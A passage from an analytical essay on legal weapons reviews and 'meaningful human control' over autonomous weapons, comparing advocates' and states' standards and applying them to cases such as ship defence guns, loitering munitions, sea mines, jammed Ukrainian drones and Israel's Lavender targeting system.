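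The tests for a "new" weapon give different answers. The British policy of reviewing any change in use or capability would probably cover the update, since the weapon can now recognise something it previously missed. Buchan would ask whether the change is material. McKee and Colclough explain that under US Army rules, soldiers invalidate the original legal opinion if they modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects. The intended use is the same, because the weapon still attacks tanks, but its effects may be different. Software that has learned to recognise a tank covered in tyres may also mistake a farm trailer loaded with tyres for a tank.

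The army cannot know whether an update has changed what the weapon strikes without testing the new version, so it needs some of the evidence for a review before it can decide whether to hold one. The amount of new code is not a good guide. Programmers can rewrite the operator's display without affecting what the weapon strikes, but a small change to how closely an object must match a target can greatly increase the number of civilian vehicles it hits. New training data can have the same effect without any change to the code.

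A practical solution is for the reviewers to list in the original approval which functions engineers may update, and to set a maximum error rate for each kind of civilian vehicle. Engineers would test every new version on a stored collection of images, which takes little time, and send it back to the lawyers if it exceeded a limit. They would have to keep some images from the developers, who might otherwise tune the software to pass. They would also need new images of whatever prompted the update, in this case tanks and civilian vehicles carrying tyres, and these may take longer to obtain than the update itself.

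McKee and Colclough also propose ways to speed up legal reviews. They call the army's central review office a "single point of failure" that cannot keep up with innovation at the front. Lawyers serving with the troops could do preliminary reviews, with final approval higher up. The central office could also approve a basic system and leave the review of later modifications to lawyers at the headquarters running the campaign, or set up a fast-track board that uses AI to screen and prioritise cases.

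These proposals would all save time, but lawyers near the front may not have the engineers they need. Buchan accepts that even a commander can in principle carry out an Article 36 review with legal advice, but doubts this would work for complicated AI, because people on a battlefield may be unable to consult the relevant experts. Approving the basic system centrally therefore seems the best of these proposals, as long as the central office also sets the tests that later versions must pass. A lawyer at the front could then check the results without reassessing the whole weapon.

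None of the rules about modifications deals properly with a change of place. When an army moves its munitions from the front to the highway, the civilian share of strikes rises from 1% to 50%, even though the munitions themselves are unchanged. The move might count as a change in use under the British test. If it doesn't, only the conditions on the original approval can cover it.

### Weapons that learn in the field

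Engineers usually train machine-learning software during development, then stop the learning, test the result and issue a fixed version. A system can also keep learning after the army has fielded it, so the version used in an attack may differ from the one the reviewers approved. Lundgren and Wood think that a system which learns in real time, and might alter its own program, almost certainly could not undergo the testing that armed forces need before they can permissibly field a weapon.

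The simplest answer is to forbid weapons from learning in the field. A weapon can still record data, which engineers use to train the next version at a base, and the army then only has to review the update. Weapons adapt somewhat more slowly this way, but the loss is small for a munition that destroys itself in its first attack, because it has little time to learn anything. The case for learning in the field is stronger for reusable vehicles, and for fleets that share what each vehicle has recorded.

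Engineers could also allow learning in some functions and block it in others. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting suggested doing this through programming or physical limits in the hardware. This division can still leave civilians at risk. The speaker gave the example of a ground robot that is allowed to attack only a certain object, under strict limits, but is free to choose its own route. It could drive through a village on the way to the target and harm civilians. The limits must therefore cover every function that can hurt people, including those unrelated to targeting.

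How a change affects the risk to civilians also matters. A gun that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving lorry is doing its approved job better, and there is little for a lawyer to reconsider. If it learns that lorries are easiest to hit when they stop at a market, it has become more dangerous to civilians, although its goal is still to hit lorries. Engineers might prevent this by setting a fixed minimum distance from populated places, but only if they foresee the problem and the sensors can recognise such places.

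Many lawyers and engineers favour repeated reviews throughout the weapon's life, as in Australia's 2024 guide. In practice this may differ little from Buchan's test of material change, because a state applying that test must still monitor a learning system to know whether it has changed materially.

The more serious difficulty is timing. Article 36 is supposed to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield, but a monthly review would discover a dangerous behavior only after the weapon had perhaps used it for weeks. To prevent this, each review has to cover what the weapon does now and everything it might reasonably learn before the next one. That is possible only if engineers tightly restrict the learning or reviews are very frequent, and neither is easy in a war. Five hundred vehicles that learn separately can become five hundred slightly different weapons, and reviewers may not be able to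 reach them. Engineers are working on systems that would report their own changes, which could help reviewers decide what to check first.

Backstrom and Henderson are more hopeful than most about weapons that learn. They imagine a system that observes which targets human operators approve and gradually learns to judge both the status of a target and proportionality. Its instructors would treat it like a junior officer, granting it more autonomy only if it did well in exercises. Relying on past performance is riskier with a machine than with an officer, although armies have never been able to test an officer's judgement exhaustively either. A good officer usually notices when a situation is unlike anything in training and can ask for guidance, whereas recognition software may label an unfamiliar object with high confidence. The system would also learn the operators' mistakes.

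### What counts as the weapon in a network

The munition discussed so far carries its own sensors and software. But in many modern systems, a drone finds the target, a computer elsewhere classifies it, and a launcher many kilometres away fires the missile. The review has to cover whichever parts of the system determine what the missile hits.

Israel's Iron Dome detects incoming rockets, predicts where they will land and fires interceptors. Buchan counts it as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying the target to engaging it. For parties to the Protocol, where a weapon system ends often makes little difference, since a separate targeting sensor still needs a review as a means of warfare. It matters more in the United States, which according to Buchan reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A classification program that serves several launchers could go unreviewed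 there if the lawyers regarded it as separate from all of them.

Iron Dome's makers designed its parts to work together. In looser networks, the combination of parts may change from one attack to the next. With ten sensors, four classification programs and five launchers, there are 200 ways to choose one of each, and testing every combination 3,000 times would take 600,000 trials. Testing the parts separately requires far fewer trials but can miss errors that occur only when the parts are used together. A drone may locate a lorry correctly and a missile may fly accurately to the coordinates, but if the data arrives two minutes late, a different vehicle may be there.

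Networks can also make a weapon safer. Backstrom and Henderson cite a finding that combining several sensors can improve identification up to tenfold over a single sensor. Reviewers who examined one component on its own would miss that benefit too.

The latest UN definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which the GGE adopted in September 2026, may further widen what a legal review covers. It includes weapons and technological components "operating together" that are "capable" of selecting and engaging a target. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which the lawyer Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), takes to mean only those meaningfully linked to the weapon. On that reading, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would have fallen outside the definition, because the battery can fire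 without it.

The chair of the GGE said that the new wording means the same as the old. Sari doubts this, because parts of a network can operate together without anyone having designed them as a single weapon. Which sensor finds the target and which computer confirms it may depend on the circumstances, so it may be impossible to tell in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon system. If being capable of contributing is enough, equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare might count as part of a weapon system merely because it could feed data into an attack, and states might have to review it under Article 36. Sari says it is unclear whether the states intended this, but not that it would necessarily be a mistake. Lundgren and Wood object to the word "capable" for a related reason. Many systems built only to destroy equipment can also kill people, for example when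 debris falls on a town.

The definition cannot by itself expand what Article 36 requires, because the duty to review comes from the Protocol and the definition is part of a set of elements for a possible future agreement. A government could adopt the broad definition for other purposes and use a narrower one in its reviews. But reviewers have no agreed definition of their own, so a text that states adopted by consensus is likely to influence them. Sari's concern is therefore reasonable, although a duty to review weather stations remains unlikely.

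There is also a good argument for examining some supporting components. The flight data that the American rocket-defence system receives is harmless in itself, but the system relies on it to avoid civilian aircraft and may fire at an airliner if the data is wrong. A full legal review of every radar and data link would be excessive, however. The reviewers could approve the weapon on condition that it uses only listed sources and that its data meets set standards of accuracy and age. Engineers would then test each source against those standards, and the weapon would hold fire if the data failed them.

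Somebody also has to be responsible for the network as a whole. Backstrom and Henderson report that, except for command and control systems, no single programme manager in the American armed forces "owned" the performance of such combined systems. They contrast this with leading car manufacturers, which assign responsibility for each component, each system and the finished car. They suggest that lawyers and engineers identify the points at which a failure could break the law, then assign testing and responsibility for each one to the manufacturer or to a particular part of the armed forces.

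## What meaningful human control means

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and had considered this legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL. In *Killer Robots* (April 2013), the organisation Article 36 pointed out that a promise of human control means little by itself, since somebody always sets at least some parameters of a weapon's mission. It asked Britain to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". At that stage, this required that planners and operators have adequate information, that an operator start the attack by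 a positive action, and that the people responsible answer for the outcome.

### The four elements

By 2016 the list had grown to four elements. In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, the organisation Article 36 (2016) starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts, without understanding why, is not really in control. "Meaningful" control requires more than pressing the button. Richard Moyes, who runs the organisation, worked out the elements with the political scientist Heather Roff, and *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) explains them in more detail.

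The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent, meaning that it responds in expected ways, seldom breaks down, and works in a way its users can understand. Reliability includes failing safely, so a munition that loses its radio link and keeps searching for targets when it should have disarmed itself would not meet this requirement. A weapon that only its designers can operate sensibly would also fall short, because Roff and Moyes want interfaces suited to the practical user "and not for an ideal user in a lab". Good engineering is not enough, because a weapon that is predictable in a desert can be unpredictable in a town.

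The user also needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the place where it will operate. A commander who knows that a munition attacks armoured vehicles, but not that its target profile also fits some tractors, does not understand the technology well enough. Knowing the munition perfectly is still not enough if the commander's information about the area is a week old. A warhead that produces a large blast and flying fragments requires more knowledge of the surroundings than a narrow projectile does.

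Human judgement has to be timely, with the potential to intervene. A commander who studies footage of a road at dawn and sends a weapon to search it at dusk would fail this element, because the information is out of date. A commander who releases a weapon for three days with no way to recall it would probably fail too. The organisation says that intervention may be necessary for systems that operate for longer periods, but it does not require a way to recall every weapon. Roff and Moyes accept that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system might step in when events move too fast for people. Relying on another system is realistic for missile defence, but an automatic cut-off is better counted as part of the technology than as human action.

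Accountability has to extend beyond the commander to the people who built and maintained the weapon and supplied the information. Suppose a munition hits an ambulance. The commander relied on the manufacturer's error rate, which the manufacturer had measured correctly but in a different climate, and nobody was responsible for checking whether it still applied. If no rule makes any of them answerable, the accountability requirement is not met, even if they all acted in good faith. People who expect to be held accountable also tend to check more carefully before an attack.

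All four elements are matters of degree, and strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. In *Evaluating the capacity for 'meaningful human control' in weapon review processes* (2017), the organisation Article 36 suggests that a system with a broad target profile might need tighter limits on area and time than one with a narrow profile. But each element needs a minimum of its own, because perfect accountability does not help a commander who has no idea what the weapon will hit.

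### Two other accounts

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, looked at what advocates had written and at how armed forces already use weapons, and asked what the acceptable cases have in common. They arrived at three components:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
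- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon so that people can control it, and the armed forces have trained its operators properly.

No single person needs to know everything about an attack. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may rely on the lawyers and staff officers who chose it, as long as each of them answers for their own part.

Horowitz and Scharre, unlike the organisation Article 36, do not require that humans be able to intervene after launch. They were reacting to a stricter 2014 proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons. ICRAC wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have fought without full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can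 recall a thrown rock. Because ICRAC's standard would also prohibit weapons as old as the sling, it cannot be used to identify what is new about autonomy.

This is a good answer to ICRAC's wording, but it doesn't settle the question of intervention. A thrown rock lands within seconds, so very little can change before it hits, whereas a munition may search for hours. Using present practice as the standard is also risky, because it makes whatever armed forces do now acceptable by definition. Roff and Moyes leave open how far existing practice should set the standard, and note that people already have limited control over some existing weapons.

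In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) asked what makes a person responsible for the behaviour of a machine. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of ordinary human action. Under that theory, people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it was their own and would have responded to strong reasons for acting differently. A brainwashed person acts from a process that somebody else installed, and a person acting out of a phobia may be unable to respond to such reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process by which people act, and turn the two conditions into requirements for the weapon and its users.

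Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call one condition for meaningful human control "tracking". The system's behaviour must follow the relevant human reasons, and must change when those reasons or the facts change. If a commander would call off a strike because children are present, the system must detect children when they are there, not detect them when they are absent, and hold fire when they are present. A system can have a good record without meeting this condition. They describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without error. It was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

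The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person in the design or use of the system who can understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and who recognizes that other people may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be able to stop the harm when it happens. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

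The theory is most useful for explaining how responsibility can disappear without anyone behaving badly. Suppose the programmers know exactly what a weapon cannot do, but assume that the commanders are responsible for using it properly. The commanders accept that responsibility, but overestimate the weapon because their training was poor. Nobody both knows the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control. Better training might fix this, but a stricter law on commanders' liability would not, because the commanders already accept their responsibility.

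Oddly, the theory also implies that a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon to commit a war crime has meaningful control over it, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the crime can be traced to the commander. Meaningful control is therefore necessary for acceptable use but does not guarantee it. The people in control may also be far from the battlefield, because the system can track the reasons of designers or lawmakers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robots of 2018 could not meet the tracking condition if they started attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings. But they left open that a future weapon might meet it, even if nobody made a decision shortly before each attack.

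### Where a person sits and what a person controls

Discussions of autonomous weapons often describe people as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. A person in the loop has to approve each strike. A person on the loop watches the weapon and can stop it. People are out of the loop if they can do neither. These labels describe a person's role, but how much control that person has depends on what they know and can do.

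A person can be in the loop and still control nothing of importance. Horowitz and Scharre, borrowing from the philosopher Peter Asaro, imagine someone in a room who has to press a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. They do regard a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range as in control, even though the pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers and the missile then guides itself, because the pilot understands the missile, knows the situation and uses that knowledge to decide whether to fire. Noel Sharkey, the chair of ICRAC, also looks beyond whether a person is in the loop. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* distinguishes levels of control and judges them by how people reason, which matters a great deal when they have only seconds to decide.

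People also disagree about what the person is supposed to control. In 2014 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) noted that the phrase "meaningful human control" was spreading without the words "over individual attacks". Some readers took it to mean control over weapon systems, while others took it to mean control over the functions of selecting and striking targets.

Control over a weapon means that its users can direct and limit it, which depends largely on its design. Control over its life cycle is broader and includes development, testing, training and the investigation of mistakes. Control over an attack concerns one use of the weapon at one place and time. An army might test an anti-radar munition thoroughly, train its crews well and investigate every accident. If a captain then launches forty of the munitions over a province without knowing where the civilian airports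 are, the army has poor control over the attack despite its good control over the life cycle.

Roff and Moyes argue that control over the attack is essential and that the other parts of meaningful human control exist to make it possible. A person must exercise this control at the tactical level, which they define as the lowest level at which somebody must make a legal judgement, so a general's approval of a whole campaign is not enough. In their view, a person must also make a new judgement before a weapon moves from one attack to the next. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are more permissive, since they would accept control by people further back in the chain. Whether existing law already requires the stricter form of control is a separate dispute.

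A weakness of the stricter view is that nobody has defined where one attack ends and another begins. A single attack can include several strikes on several objects. If a group of armoured vehicles is in a valley that the commander knows well, striking all of them is plausibly one attack. If the same vehicles are scattered over a whole region, the commander knows much less about the surroundings of each, and the organisation Article 36 admits that the law does not define when this knowledge becomes too little. It fears that autonomy will gradually stretch the word "attack" until one approval covers an entire operation. Commanders could then approve an operation as lawful overall even though some of its strikes would be unlawful if judged separately.

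### Limits on targets, area, time and number

One way to preserve human control is to limit how much a weapon can do after each human decision. The organisation Article 36 argues that, in any given environment, letting a weapon operate over a larger area or for longer makes the results harder to predict and so reduces control. The environment also matters, since a commander may understand a large stretch of open sea better than a few streets.

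The munition from the testing example, which misidentifies 1% of civilian vehicles, shows how the limits work. Suppose the search area contains 20 civilian vehicles at the start, 30 more enter every hour, and the army has launched enough munitions to hit everything they classify as military. In one hour the munitions examine 50 civilian vehicles, and the chance that they hit at least one is about 40%. In ten hours they examine 320 and would be expected to hit about three. If the area is four times as large, with the same traffic density and a boundary twice as long for vehicles to cross, they would be expected to hit about seven in ten hours.

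Limiting the number of strikes caps the number of possible mistakes. Two munitions can hit at most two civilian vehicles, even if traffic is far heavier than the commander expected or the software is much worse than it was in tests. Restricting the types of target reduces the error rate. If the munitions searched only for mobile air-defence launchers and misidentified 1 civilian vehicle in 10,000, the chance of even one mistaken strike in the large area over ten hours would be about one in fifteen. None of these limits requires a person to watch the munitions in flight, although supervision would help if the traffic suddenly changed.

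The Red Cross has built its proposal from limits of this kind. With SIPRI it held a two-day expert workshop in Stockholm in June 2019 to find out what human control requires in practice, and SIPRI (2020) published the joint findings. The ICRC's position of May 2021 then recommended a treaty that would limit four things for any autonomous weapon it did not ban:

- the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature;
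- the duration, area and scale of use, so that people can exercise judgement over a specific attack;
- the situations of use, for example to places without civilians or civilian objects;
- the interaction between people and machine, so that somebody can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

The ICRC's March 2026 restatement keeps this structure but is stricter in places. It limits use to situations where no civilians are present, which the 2021 version gave only as an example of a limit on situations. This would rule out using even an accurate anti-tank weapon on a road with civilian traffic. The restatement also requires a weapon to destroy or neutralise itself where necessary, which is useful if the user loses contact with it.

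Both versions would ban two kinds of weapon outright. The first is unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The 2026 text also applies this test to how the weapon functions. The second is autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. In 2021 the ICRC based this ban partly on ethics and partly on protecting civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight because they are wounded or have surrendered. The 2026 paper leaves ethics aside and stresses that a person's legal status can change very quickly before a strike. For example, a soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands becomes protected at once, but a target profile based on body heat would not detect the change.

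The ban on targeting people would not protect everyone an autonomous weapon might kill. A weapon that strikes tanks will kill their crews, and the ICRC would restrict such weapons but not ban them. The organisation Article 36 compares this distinction between people and vehicles to the one between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines. It argues that processing people as targets by machine is dehumanising, but this seems a weaker reason for the distinction, since a soldier in a tank also dies by machine processing. The legal argument is stronger, because tanks are military by nature and their crews surrender less often and less suddenly than soldiers on foot.

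### Why advocates want both a ban and a duty

Advocates often call this combination of bans and limits the two-tier approach. The ICRC says it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons. The organisation Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) divides the duty into three parts. Users must sufficiently understand the weapon, sufficiently evaluate where they will use it, and limit the duration and area of its use enough to apply the law meaningfully. States would ban any system that nobody can use in line with those duties, as well as systems that target people.

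A ban on uncontrollable weapons and a duty on users to keep control of their weapons each cover a gap in the other. With only the duty, a state could develop and stockpile a weapon that nobody can control, and leave a commander to discover the problem in the middle of a war, when refusing to use it might lead to deaths. The ban alone would leave controllable weapons unregulated. For example, a ship's missile-defence gun is controllable, but a crew could still leave it on automatic in a harbour beneath a civilian flight path. The duty would make that use unlawful while still allowing the ship to carry the gun.

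The combination also addresses governments' concern about losing their missile defences. The organisation Article 36 would include these systems in a treaty but not ban them, because operators can understand what triggers them, control where and for how long they run, and use them against incoming weapons, not people. Excluding them from the treaty would be simpler, but a state could then avoid its rules by calling almost any weapon defensive.

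Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) proposes a third obligation, a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. This duty would guide how the other rules are interpreted and cover technologies that their drafters had not foreseen. It would also apply to the police, unlike a rule about "attacks" as IHL defines them. But because the duty is so broad, it is the part of a treaty that governments are most likely to interpret differently from one another.

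### Rival wordings

Several other phrases compete with "meaningful human control". Applying them to a munition that searches an area for six hours without a radio link is a simple way to test what difference they make. Under the approach of the organisation Article 36, the user would probably have to confine the munition to a small, well-understood area or not launch it, because nobody could intervene after launch.

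The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can exercise judgement entirely before launch, so a commander who thought carefully about the six hours might satisfy this wording even with no power to act afterwards. "Appropriate" also allows the level to vary with the weapon and the situation. The practical difference between requiring judgement and requiring control may be smaller than the wording suggests, because Horowitz and Scharre list further requirements in the American directive as it stood in 2015, including time limits on a system's operation and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The organisation Article 36 treats control as the means by which a person's judgement affects the machine. A commander may correctly judge after an hour that the attack has become unlawful, but cannot stop it if the munition has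 no radio.

The UN talks now use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It includes control as well as judgement, so it is harder to satisfy with judgement alone. But "meaningful" suggests a minimum that applies everywhere, and replacing it with "context-appropriate" makes the requirement depend on the circumstances. That could mean more control in a city, or less in a fast-moving battle where control is inconvenient. The organisation Article 36 preferred "meaningful" partly because it is general and partly because, unlike "sufficient", it connotes human dignity. Two governments could accept the UN wording and still disagree about the six-hour munition.

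Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace control with command. They argue that "control" assumes simple machines and amounts to micromanagement. Their model is mission command, which has roots in the Prussian army. Leaders set the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and trust subordinates to decide how to achieve it. On this view, the commander could launch the six-hour munition with a clear statement of intent and leave the rest to the machine.

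The comparison with subordinates is doubtful. Mission command works because a lieutenant understands the purpose of an order, notices when circumstances have made it pointless, and answers for the result. Hepworth and colleagues themselves find that machines satisfy some principles of mission command only in certain contexts. The charge of micromanagement also seems misplaced, because neither the organisation Article 36 nor Horowitz and Scharre require a person to steer the weapon or approve every strike.

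Under "human certification", the main human decision would come before fielding, when people would certify, after rigorous testing, that a weapon performs well enough for a defined use. Testers have time and data that an operator under fire may lack. The six-hour munition could pass if it had done well in similar conditions. But a commander cannot learn from certification, or from a weapons review, who is in the search area today. Certification is therefore a good way to establish that the technology is reliable, but a poor substitute for the other three elements.

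### Is the standard too vague?

Critics have complained from the start that nobody can say exactly what "meaningful" means. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the phrase could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase", or lead to bad policy because it appears to settle questions that remain open. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the United States criticises the standard as subjective. Some supporters partly agree. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a US Air University paper, Cook recommends the standard but calls it "useless, and potentially harmful" without further refinement, and proposes a three-factor test.

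Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a report for ICRAC, say the "constructive ambiguity" of "meaningful human control" lets states talk without first agreeing on where automation ends and autonomy begins, though they too think the phrase needs more precise content. The organisation Article 36 says it always meant the phrase to structure the debate rather than settle it. It adds that replacing "meaningful" with "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would not help, because each would leave open how much control is enough.

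A better defence of the word "meaningful" is that the law of war already relies on open standards. Commanders must take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" civilian harm, and no treaty gives a number for either. On proportionality, the organisation Article 36 wrote in 2013 that nobody can explain where the tipping point lies and that finding it takes a moral judgement. Armed forces still apply these standards every day, and few people propose to abolish the proportionality rule because it lacks a formula, so there is little reason to reject "meaningful" merely because it is open.

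The defence has limits, however. Decades of military manuals, training and court judgments have given "feasible" and "excessive" much of their meaning, but "meaningful human control" has no comparable record. A commander decides whether harm is excessive with a particular target in view, whereas engineers have to build in the means of control years earlier, and they cannot tell from the word "meaningful" whether a munition needs a radio link. Practice could eventually settle such questions, but probably not before armies have bought a great many munitions.

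Specific limits are therefore the best reply to the objection, although they answer only part of it. It is fairly easy to establish whether a weapon targets people, how long it searches and how many strikes it can make. Predictability is much harder to establish. When the ICRC published its position in 2021, Scharre told Defense One (2021) that he expected the debate to turn to what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon". Every weapon is unpredictable to some degree, so a ban needs a threshold, which the ICRC expresses with the word "sufficiently".

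The organisation Article 36 would keep the treaty short by having states agree general rules first and apply them to particular technologies later. The treaty would not specify, for instance, whether a user can sufficiently understand a target profile for tanks that a machine-learning system has produced. Somebody would have to examine how that system works and how its output affects the weapon's behaviour. This approach makes a treaty easier to write and slower to become outdated, but it leaves the hardest decisions to whoever examines the system, which in most cases would be the state that wants the weapon.

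## Hard cases for human control, and how well people supervise machines

A standard of human control is useful only if it gives sensible answers about real weapons. The five cases below differ mainly in how good the user's information is and whether somebody can judge and intervene in time. These are two of the four elements of human control that the organisation Article 36 asks for.

### A ship's gun, a radar-seeking munition and a sea mine

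A close-in defence gun, such as the Phalanx or the Goalkeeper, is a warship's last protection against missiles. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at an incoming object without human approval. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, so nobody could usefully approve each burst. Even so, *Increasing complexity*, a report by Kayser and Pletsch (2023) for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, finds that these guns have raised far fewer concerns than newer weapons. The gun stays in a known place, its users are beside it even when the ship moves, and its target profile is simple (projectiles in the sky).

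The crew therefore knows what will trigger the gun and what else is nearby, and the captain who ordered automatic mode answers for the result. Intervention is the weak point because the crew can't reconsider individual bursts, but it can decide when to switch automatic mode on and can switch it off if an airliner approaches. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting said that stationary missile defences run autonomously 95% of the time, and that human action at particular points still helps to keep them under control, though another speaker reported that Iron Dome had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for threats. The crew has enough control on the open sea, but near civilian air traffic it has enough only if somebody keeps the gun out of automatic mode until a real threat appears.

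A loitering munition that seeks radar signals is harder to judge. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) cite the Israeli Harpy as one of several weapons that show autonomous target selection is not new. The Harpy's target profile can be narrow, which makes what triggers an attack fairly predictable. But a radar signal doesn't show what is around the radar, so the commander has to know the surroundings of every place where a radar might appear.

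The enemy also influences when and where the strike happens. The munition can't detect a mobile radar that is switched off, so the radar's crew can drive it into a hospital courtyard and switch it on there, hours after the commander last looked at the area. This risk grows with the munition's flight time. The ICRC's meeting heard about two loitering munitions for which a human still chose the target. The Hero 30 could fly for 30 minutes with a half-kilogram warhead, and the TARES for four hours with a 20-kilogram one. An autonomous Hero 30 would leave much less time for the surroundings to change than an autonomous TARES, and would probably do less damage if they did. The commander has enough control over a short search of a small, recently surveyed area. A search lasting hours over a region with towns would fail the test unless somebody could watch the area and recall the munition.

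The sea mine is the oldest of the five weapons and leaves people the least control. Even a fairly sophisticated one, the Mark 60 CAPTOR, is hard to control. It sits on a tether at the bottom of the sea, compares what it detects with stored signatures of submarines, and launches a torpedo when it finds a match. According to a speaker at the ICRC's meeting, nobody can communicate with such a mine once it is in place. Some mines shut down after a set number of weeks, but others stay active for as long as the battery lasts.

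Suppose one civilian vessel a day passes within range of a mine that misidentifies 1 in 1,000. If no submarine sets it off first, the chance that it attacks a civilian vessel is about 5% over eight weeks and about 31% over a year. Better target recognition would lower both figures, but the mine would still attack a submarine after a ceasefire. States reduce the danger by telling other states where they have laid mines, and sometimes by removing them afterwards. A mine with good target recognition, a short fixed life and a declared location might just meet the standard of meaningful human control, but one that runs until its battery dies does not, because the judgement of the people who laid it is long out of date by then.

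A traditional contact mine, which explodes when a hull touches it, fails the test of meaningful human control even more clearly. The people who lay it don't know which ship will set it off, even though its mechanism is completely predictable and any sailor can understand it.

### A drone that loses its radio link

Russian jamming often cuts the connection between Ukrainian pilots and their drones, and Ukrainian firms have responded with software that can finish an attack without the pilot. Wood and colleagues report that the manufacturer TAF Drones advertises a "Last Mile module" that keeps targeting precise after communication fails, even if the target is moving. This claim comes from advertising, so it is weak evidence of how often such drones hit the right vehicle in combat.

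How much control the pilot has depends on whether they chose a target before the link failed. Suppose the pilot has just identified and marked an armoured vehicle, and the drone is 400 metres away, flying at 20 metres a second, when the jamming starts. The pilot has lost only the chance to call off the attack during the last 20 seconds. That is about as much control as someone has over an ordinary guided missile, and it is enough. If the link fails before the pilot has chosen a target, and the software then looks for something resembling a tank, the drone has become an autonomous weapon. The pilot's control then depends entirely on the limits on where and for how long the drone may search.

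In an awkward intermediate case, the marked vehicle drives behind a barn, a different one comes out, and the software follows that one. The drone then strikes a vehicle the pilot did not approve as a target. Engineers could make the drone abandon the attack whenever it loses sight of its target for more than a moment, but the army would then miss some targets it wanted to hit.

At the ICRC's meeting, somebody asked what should happen if an unmanned vehicle with an automatic protection system lost its communications. The speaker replied that nobody should use the system if the channels were unreliable, and that an operator who let it continue would be accountable. The Ukrainian module exists because channels are unreliable, so the first rule would ground the drones. Holding the operator accountable is more practical. A pilot who launches into heavy jamming should expect to lose the link, and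 should mark only a target that will still be lawful to hit if nobody can stop the attack.

### Approving a target in twenty seconds

In the last case, Israel's Lavender system, a person approves every target. Lavender marks suspected members of armed groups and gives each person a risk score. Wood and colleagues write that the score draws on phone calls, messaging data, social media connections and frequent changes of address. They add that most of what outsiders know comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. A related system, Gospel, proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets.

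Sources disagree about how carefully people checked these recommendations. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), citing Human Rights Watch and the journalist Yuval Abraham, describes officers who approved targets in as little as twenty seconds, which they used mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Israel says that a human operator must always approve a strike, and has compared its software to a glorified Excel sheet. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. Relying on a later *Washington Post* investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

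*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study of Israeli military personnel, reports more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. A reader quotes the passage below Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026). At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 targets in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour each, the same work would take 18,500 hours and need about 90 officers for those five weeks. A large army could find 90 officers, so the number of targets does not prove that the approvals were careless. But careful checks take much more labour, and it must be tempting to save it.

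If the 20 seconds were the only check, human control failed, because the officer had too little information and no real chance to exercise judgement. If other analysts had already examined the evidence for each name, a quick final confirmation could be enough, just as a pilot may rely on the staff officers who chose a target. In the account by Kahn and colleagues, commanders set the acceptable level of confidence, so it is clearer who is responsible. But the account does not establish that anybody examined the evidence against a particular person.

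Approval is nominal when the person giving it lacks the time, information or authority to refuse. *Signals in the Noise* adds another cause, an institution that rewards speed over verification. On the unfavourable reading of the Gaza reports, the approving officer had less control than the crew of a ship's gun that fires without anyone's approval. The crew can see the airspace around the ship and has set the gun to fire only within a few kilometres and only while a threat lasts, whereas the officer saw just a name and a score. A rule that required only that a person approve each attack would therefore forbid the ship's gun but allow the system over which people had less control.

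### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

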